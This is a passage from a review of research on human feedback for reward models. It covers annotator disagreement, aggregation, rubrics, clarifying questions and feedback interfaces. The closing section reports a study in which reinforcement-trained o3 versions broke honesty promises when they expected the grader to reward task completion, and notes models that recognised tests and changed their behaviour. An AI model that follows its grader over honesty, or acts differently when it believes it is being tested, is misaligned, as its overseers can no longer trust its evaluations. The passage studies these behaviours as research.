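*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether people prefer answers that draw on stored information about them, is an exception. Ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). They repeated 74 percent of their strong preferences and 59 percent of their slight ones, though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. Participants were judging answers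 to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so difficulty applying someone else's standard cannot explain why their preferences changed.

People may be even less consistent when they interpret a text. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into passages and assigned each a function, such as "disruption" or "return", then repeated the work weeks or months later. The expert's chance-corrected agreement with earlier attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 on where passages began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their functions. The expert had written the list of functions, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the low agreement.

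### Agreement between people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of judgements. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers, and they disagreed about which was better in 39 percent of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer, and their scores favoured different answers in 24 percent of pairs. These figures leave out pairs for which nobody had more than a slight preference.

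Screening annotators does not remove the disagreement. *HREF* (2024) used only annotators who got at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. These annotators spent about three minutes on each real comparison and still agreed only 67 percent of the time on average, which is within the range of agreement rates in the OpenAI and Anthropic projects of 2020 to 2022. Some disagreements are mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63 percent of disagreements were between an annotator who called a tie and one who chose a side. When both annotators chose a side, they usually chose the same one.

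How much annotators agree depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's scores for 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.97. Correlations that high are easier to reach when the answers vary widely in quality.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation teams need to know why people disagree, because each cause calls for a different response. Retraining may help someone who makes careless mistakes, but it won't help if the instructions are unclear. Clearer instructions can specify whose values to apply, but annotators will still hold different values.

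Questions with an obvious answer can help detect careless annotators. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and some pairs were identical. They gave the identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 ratings, so inattention probably explains little of their disagreement about the other pairs.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that repeating questions can reveal more about an annotator's diligence than comparing their answers with an expert's, especially when opinion is evenly divided. If careful people are split evenly between two answers, a careful annotator will match the expert only half the time, as someone guessing would. But the careful annotator will usually repeat their own choice, while the guesser will do so only half the time. The method assumes that careful people seldom change their minds,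 so an annotator whose criteria had changed could look careless.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the answer pairs on which annotators disagreed. Answer length contributed to the disagreement in about 40 percent of them, and ambiguous user requests in about 20 percent. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, contributed in 14 percent of the MultiPref sample and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste or interpretation. However, a hurried annotator might also choose by length, so the categories do not completely rule out carelessness.

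### What each cause does to a single score

Random labeling errors bring a reward model's scores closer together but leave them in the same order. If 90 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 30 percent of the labels are reversed at random, A still wins 66 percent of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, saw the same pattern when they reversed labels in four data sets. They write that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong, but with 30 percent reversed, their reward models kept only 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy. At the lower figure, a model that had been right 70 percent of the time would be right 55 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. Random reversals may also be too mild a test,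 because real disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous requests, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out.

Unclear instructions can produce a preference that nobody intended. Suppose the instructions do not mention length, and 70 percent of annotators assume that longer answers are better while the rest assume the opposite. Each annotator is consistent, but the reward model learns to score long answers about 0.85 higher than short ones. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards long answers for everyone, which one sentence about length in the instructions could have prevented.

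Differences of value remain even when everyone has understood the task. Suppose people compare three responses to a question about a dangerous but legal hobby:

| | 60 percent of people | 40 percent of people |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Direct answer | Answer with a warning |
| Second | Answer with a warning | Refusal |
| Worst | Refusal | Direct answer |

With 100 comparisons of each pair, the direct answer wins 120 times, the answer with a warning 140 times and the refusal 40 times. Bradley–Terry scores rise with the number of wins, so the answer with a warning comes first, although most people prefer the direct one. Without the refusal, the direct answer would have come first, by 60 wins to 40.

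*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard RLHF implicitly combines people's preferences in this way, using a voting rule called the Borda count. The warning may well be a sensible compromise, but developers who use a single score have adopted this rule without necessarily meaning to, and the winner can depend on which other answers they included.

A single score also doesn't show how much annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 and measured the gap it predicted between the scores of two answers. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed which answer was better, and still averaged 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

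### Rubrics

Many developers now give judges a rubric, a list of separate criteria, instead of asking only for an overall verdict. This resembles Simard and colleagues' advice in *Machine Teaching* to break a complicated concept into simpler ones. Some evidence suggests that it helps people agree. In *DMoERM* (2024), annotators who first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, agreed on the overall choice more often than those who chose directly.

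Rubrics can also help a model predict which answers people prefer. In one experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model derived 12 criteria from people's choices. The researchers had a model score answers on these criteria, then used the choices to set the weight of each criterion. The weighted rubric correctly predicted 72.8 percent of other people's choices, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model that judged without a rubric. The test used only strong preferences, and the weighted rubric had the advantage of being trained on choices from the same study.

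The related-work section of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* credits recent work on reward models for the use of rubrics and does not mention machine teaching. Machine teaching's practice of breaking a judgement into parts carries over easily to open-ended text, but the researchers were already doing this, so knowing about the older work might have changed little. The main difference is that Simard's teachers chose the parts themselves and could revise them when the model made a mistake.

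### Revised guidelines

Guidelines for annotators also change during a project. Lambert describes the first weeks of a data contract as calibration, and expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches. Relabelling whole groups at once, as in structured labeling and the crowdsourcing system Revolt, could save some of that early work. This would be harder with comparisons of long answers, since two answers can differ in many ways and a new guideline may affect only some of those differences.

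In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested an automated method that resembles Revolt. Five language models judged texts by a rubric, and one of them also rewrote the criteria on which the five disagreed most. For summaries of news articles, the judges' agreement with one another rose from about 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

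Han and Kim's method does not have a person settle disputes, as Revolt did with the person who had commissioned the labels, so the new wording can be clear and still not match what people want. Their review of earlier work covers recent research on language-model judges and does not mention Revolt. Asking a person to settle the disputed criteria might have improved the result, but it would have required the human effort they were trying to avoid.

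### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can train a reward model on every annotator's judgment, rather than the majority vote, and have it predict how much opinions will vary. Zhang and colleagues' version gives each response an average score and a spread. On MultiPref, it predicted individual preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model did (66.4 and 66.3 percent). It was better at finding the pairs of responses that divided people, scoring 0.615 to the ordinary model's 0.458 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it would still miss many of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* reports that a related method made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

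Zhang and colleagues cite linguistics research in their related-work section, but not Revolt. Revolt would probably not have changed their result, because it works when one person has the authority to decide what a class includes. If users have different values, a developer can choose whom to satisfy, but that choice will not make the others agree.

### Models as judges

Language models tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed on more than 90 percent of comparisons, and people on almost 80 percent. The closest earlier counterpart to a language model annotator is the simulated oracle, whose answers were right by definition, whereas a language model can be just as consistent and still be wrong.

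In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the model judges were much more likely than the users to choose answers that used personal information. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best model judge matched the majority of three experts on 75 percent of comparisons, and model judges were stricter than the experts about whether an answer met a criterion. Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge named a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as on pairs where they agreed.

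Developers therefore already had the 2014 reminder from Amershi and colleagues that "Users Are People, Not Oracles", but it solves only part of this problem. It would have led them to expect inconsistent labels from people, but not to doubt a model judge because its answers were so consistent. The remedy is to compare models with people, as all these studies did.

Model judges can also change without warning when a company updates them. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. If its scores change, the judge must have changed. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar check on their annotators in 2020. Criteria drift limits such checks, because the fixed labels record only what people wanted when they gave them.

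### Codebooks and linguistics

Developers could have learned how to handle changing criteria from social science as well as from human-computer interaction. Social scientists have long used content analysis, a procedure described in *SCALE* (2025). Two or more researchers write a codebook, a set of rules for labelling texts, and separately apply it to perhaps 10 or 20 texts. They discuss their disagreements, refine the rules and try again, often for three to five rounds, before labelling the whole collection. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two education experts worked in much the same way on transcripts of tutoring sessions, revising their codebook weekly between January and July 2026.

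For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers applied the procedure to RLHF data, labelling the human values expressed in Anthropic's preference data. After several rounds of discussion, their agreement on a test set was 0.85 on the same scale as Han and Kim's. This was far higher than is usual for preferences, but people can agree on which values a text expresses without liking the same answers. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a codebook for model annotators too, and cites a classic work on qualitative research.

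The idea of keeping annotators' disagreement has a documented source in linguistics. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) traces research on it back to a 2005 paper by Massimo Poesio and Ron Artstein, which Zhang and colleagues also cite. The usual agreement statistics, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, come from psychology and communication research. These traditions are therefore better-documented sources than human-computer interaction for both revising guidelines and keeping disagreement.

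People who work with codebooks also know that their criteria change. One researcher Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that as you label data, "your understanding of the construct will change". Kulesza's team added a measurement of this effect and a tool that made it easier to change one's mind. EvalGen's users needed such a tool more than content analysts, who try to settle the rules before they label most of their texts. EvalGen's users were still working out their criteria as they graded, and the next change to the prompt could give them a different set of outputs.

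## 2023 to 2026: clarifying questions and feedback richer than a choice

EvalGen's users worked out what they wanted by grading outputs. People often use chatbots in a similar way, sending a vague request and then correcting the response. A chatbot could prevent some of these corrections by asking what they mean, but ordinary preference training does little to reward asking.

### Why a guess can beat a question

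In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that language models often guess what a user means because of how annotators choose between an answer and a clarifying question. Suppose someone asks when the football season starts. One reply gives the date for American football, and another asks which sport the person means. An annotator who was thinking of American football will probably choose the first reply, because it is a complete answer and the other contains no information. An annotator who was thinking of soccer might choose the clarifying question, but cannot check whether it would have led to the right date.

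*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a programming example in which a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied the code at once, but the code also removed common words, which the user had not requested. The other reply asked about the details first. An AI judge that rated only the helpfulness of each reply on its own preferred the code. A test for correct code gave both replies zero, since the first was wrong and the second contained no solution. The second reply scored much higher than the first when the score also covered the next two or three turns of the conversation.

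### Judging a reply by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models on scores of this second kind. They used factual questions that annotators had answered differently, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. For each question, a language model wrote six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model simulated the users and replied to each clarifying question, and a third model then used that reply to answer the original question.

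The researchers scored each clarifying question by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and each direct answer by the share of users it satisfied straight away. Ties went to the direct answer. They then paired up the replies and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one in each pair, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

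If three of four users mean American football and one means soccer, a direct answer about American football scores 0.75. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model can then give the correct date for either sport. If it can't give the soccer date, asking also scores 0.75, and the method favors the direct answer. The method therefore rewards asking only when the model can use the reply.

The researchers tested the method on 1,960 questions, about 60 percent of them ambiguous. The table shows how well the answers from Llama 2, a small open model, matched those the users expected, on a scale of 0 to 100.

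| What the model did | Model replies per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 1 | 21.1 |
| Always asked, after learning from examples | 2 | 25.9 |
| Always asked, with further training on an ordinary reward model's rankings | 2 | 28.3 |
| Always asked, with further training on what followed | 2 | 32.8 |
| Chose whether to ask, with further training on what followed | 1.56 | 24.3 |

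Judging clarifying questions by their results produced more useful questions than using an ordinary reward model, and the gain was about the same with Google's Gemma model. The models were less successful at learning when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, it answered 44 percent of the questions directly. Choosing that 44 percent at random would have scored 23.4, only 0.9 points lower.

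The simulated users could also see the expected answer, which real users would not have. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints may have remained. This could partly explain why always asking a clarifying question also helped when the original question had only one answer, raising the score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi think the clarifying questions themselves helped the model find the right answer.

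### The price of a question

Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting also values a question by what it leads to, but subtracts the burden of disturbing the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi count that burden only to break ties. If a direct answer would satisfy 50 of 100 users and a question would lead to the right answer for 51, their method selects the question, although all 100 have to write another message so that one more gets the right answer. If the burden on each user were a tenth of the value of a right answer, asking would have the higher expected utility only if it satisfied more than 60 users.

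CollabLLM includes a cost of this kind. It simulates several ways the conversation might continue after a reply, and averages this total over them:

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how much it counts. Interactivity is an AI judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging the conversation is.

Suppose that answering a vague request at once succeeds 40 percent of the time, with a length penalty of 0.3 and an interactivity score of 0.4. The total is 0.5. If asking a question first raises success to 80 percent, the length penalty to 0.4 and interactivity to 0.6, the total is 1.0. Now suppose the request is clear and either approach succeeds 80 percent of the time. Answering at once scores 0.9, but asking still scores 1.0 because the gain in interactivity is larger than the increase in the length penalty.

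Training made CollabLLM more likely to ask unnecessary questions. In a test with questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent before training, and on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. The interactivity bonus may be one reason.

CollabLLM calculates an expected utility, as LookOut did, but it does so during training, by averaging over possible conversations. LookOut's users could set their own utilities, whereas CollabLLM's developers fix the penalty for length in advance, so the formula doesn't adjust for a user who is in a hurry.

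Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4 percent less time than with the original model. About 57 percent of CollabLLM's users rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39 percent of the original model's users.

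The model instructed to ask questions took about 6 percent longer than the original. One of its users complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Some of the robot Simon's teachers had similarly complained of being bombarded with questions.

The older research had some documented influence here. Wu and colleagues cite the 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction by Amershi, Horvitz and others to support the point that people have to refine their requests through repeated corrections. They do not cite Horvitz's 1999 paper. Knox is an author of the other study, but its related-work section covers language models and ambiguity in language, not robots that ask their teachers questions.

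### Showing what is wrong

Suppose a chatbot summarises a meeting and puts the next one on Tuesday instead of Thursday. An annotator comparing this summary with a better one can only choose the better one. Richer feedback would let the annotator mark the sentence with the mistake, correct the day, or explain the problem in a critique. A user who has often complained that summaries leave out people's tasks could turn the complaint into a principle, such as "always list who has to do what". The students in Stumpf and colleagues' 2007 email study wanted to give reasons and rules like these.

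An edit also provides a comparison, because the corrected summary is presumably better than the original. The two differ by only one word, so the pair does not train a reward model to favor a particular length or tone. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, expect people to be more consistent when correcting something than when producing an example from scratch.

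Critiques must be converted into a form a reward model can learn from. The simplest method Metz and colleagues describe uses a classifier to score a remark as positive, neutral or negative. This discards the most useful part of the remark, since "wrong day" and "too long" both become −1. A principle can apply to answers nobody has written yet, but someone has to decide which answers it should cover. A principle that calls for a list of tasks, for example, would not suit a summary of a chat between friends.

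*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes a study in which annotators marked errors in particular passages. They looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for facts that were wrong or impossible to verify, and for missing information. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed more about each kind of error than about which of two answers was better. The researchers attribute the higher agreement to the more concrete definitions.

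In about six minutes per question, an annotator could either mark the errors in one answer or compare four answers, which make six pairs. The marks show where the errors are, while the comparisons cover more of what the model might write. In another project, writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

### Interfaces for making comparisons

Researchers in human-computer interaction have also tried to make comparison itself easier. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that uses GPT-4 to break two long answers into short claims. The interface fades claims that seem less relevant to the request and links similar claims in the two answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) presents DxHF as a case study and notes that annotators can hide the claims and read the full text instead.

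In an experiment, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary display. Their choices matched those in Anthropic's preference data 66.3 percent of the time with DxHF and 61.6 percent of the time without it (p ≈ 0.03). Among people who were not always completely certain, the gain was 6.4 points. Comparisons with DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average, so people made about one more matching choice for every six minutes of extra work.

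Shi and colleagues treat Anthropic's labels as correct, but Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63 percent of the time, so the extra matches are weak evidence of better judgement. Annotators using DxHF may also miss a qualification that GPT-4 drops or an important claim that the software fades. Shi and colleagues say the interface is unsuitable for judging coherence, tone or style, and some participants found it distracting when the answers were simple.

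*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) objects that the standard method makes the user "a mere tool performing a simple task many times". Its interface groups videos of simulated robots by similarity and displays all the groups in one chart. Users choose two groups, move videos between them if they like, and say which group is closer to the behaviour they want. The software suggests groups to compare, but users can ignore the suggestions. They can also review the comparisons they have already made. This restores some of the control that CueFlik's users had.

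A choice between groups can replace many choices between pairs. If someone prefers a group of five videos to a group of four, an earlier tool called CLRVis would record 20 comparisons. But if one of the five is worse than all four, four of those comparisons are wrong. Kompatscher and colleagues generate their training data differently. In their evaluation, experts gave 86.7 percent more preferences in the same time than with ordinary pairs. The method would be harder to use with text, because people can't take in nine long answers as quickly as nine short videos.

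### Making people fit the formula

Training a reward model on people's choices requires an assumption about how they choose. The 2017 method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and usually prefer the clip with the higher total. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the assumption that people judge the quality of the decisions in each clip. Earlier work by Knox had found that the second assumption better described how people choose.

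In their experiments, people compared routes for a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. One clip shows the vehicle driving three moves in the wrong direction and collecting a coin, for a total of −2. Another shows it driving three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher total, but the vehicle still needs 13 moves from there and can finish with only 35 points, while the vehicle in the second clip can finish with 40. Someone who judges the decisions will prefer the second clip, and a program designed to treat choices as comparisons of totals will misinterpret that preference.

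Researchers usually respond to such a mismatch by changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose, in three ways:

- **Showing the numbers:** People saw each clip's total or a measure of how poor its decisions were. This made their choices fit the corresponding formula better.
- **Training:** People learned to judge by totals or by decisions. This worked for both formulas on the original task. When people moved to a new task, it worked only for totals, perhaps because learning to calculate the quality of decisions had tired them.
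- **Rewording the question:** Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards comparing totals. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

The training and rewording groups had only nine or ten people each, so these effects are uncertain. A closer fit did not guarantee a better reward model. People trained to compare totals did so more consistently, but the reward functions the program learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

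Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task that involved chance, the researchers asked which route people would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the question moved people significantly towards judging the decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the result because they had taught participants the correct rewards beforehand. Chatbot developers have no correct rewards to check against. If they train annotators to judge only accuracy, the choices may fit the reward model better because the annotators have stopped reporting that some answers are rude. The better fit would then hide a fault in the developers' assumptions. Cakmak and Thomaz had also trained people to teach in ways that suited a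 learning algorithm, but their participants knew exactly which concept they were teaching.

### Kinds of feedback that remain rare

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on human feedback and classified it along nine dimensions. Applied to chatbots, their framework shows how narrow the usual choice between two answers is:

| Dimension | Usual for chatbots | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evaluate an answer | Show a better one, or describe a goal or rule |
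| Expression | Click a button | Gestures, gaze, tone of voice |
| Who starts | The system asks | The person chooses what to comment on |
| Relation | Compare two answers | Judge one by itself |
| Level | One particular answer | A feature of many answers, or the judge's own expertise |
| Target | Something the person has seen | An imagined case |
| Extent | A whole answer | A word, a sentence or the model's general behaviour |
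| Options | Two | A scale, a ranking or free text |
| Sources | One kind of feedback | Several kinds together |

Metz and colleagues find few systems that let people combine several kinds of feedback, or that choose which kind would be most useful to request at a given moment. Feedback about features is also uncommon, as is feedback about the annotators themselves. For example, an annotator could say that they know little about medicine, so that their judgements of medical answers would count for less. Researchers very often ask people to compare outputs, but have rarely asked them to compare two rules or two demonstrations.

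The framework lays out possibilities but does not measure which of them would improve a model. Metz and colleagues warn that a larger set of choices can tire people and that remarks in everyday language vary more from person to person. They call for experiments to settle such questions.

Their paper still clearly shows that ideas from interactive machine learning have reached RLHF research. It cites the 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues, Cakmak and Thomaz's work on teaching, and Crayons. It also describes structured labeling, though it mistakenly calls the tool FeatureInsight. But only a small group is making these connections. Mennatallah El-Assady co-wrote both this paper and DxHF, and three of DxHF's authors also worked on the interface for comparing groups.

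### From pixel classifiers to language models

A chatbot user who writes that an answer is too long may get a shorter one within seconds, but the model usually stays the same. Users rarely see whether a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers ever changes the model, so they cannot learn to give better feedback the way Wekinator's users did.

Richer feedback also takes much more time to collect at the scale of language models. DxHF adds 18 seconds to each comparison, so using it for 65,000 comparisons, about as many as OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project collected, would take another 325 hours. Each new kind of feedback may also require changes to the interface, to the software that translates the feedback and to the reward model.

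A more basic difference is that a capable language model can learn about the process that grades it. A Crayons classifier might learn the wrong pattern from someone's brushstrokes, but it had no information about that person and could not adjust its output to please them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this kind of adjustment, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

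The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. Both copies then did a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
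|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the documents implied about the grader. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. It does not show that released chatbots, which have had safety training, behave the same way.

Better interfaces alone would not solve this problem. Clearer feedback can correct a grader that rewards the wrong answers, but when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers. The cellist could discover a bad classifier by playing because it responded to her bow the same way whether or not she was testing it. Højmark and colleagues found examples of language models that recognised a test and changed their behaviour. When one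 of them, GPT-5.5, had to choose between the grader's preferred coding style and the user's, it identified the choice as a test and followed the user.
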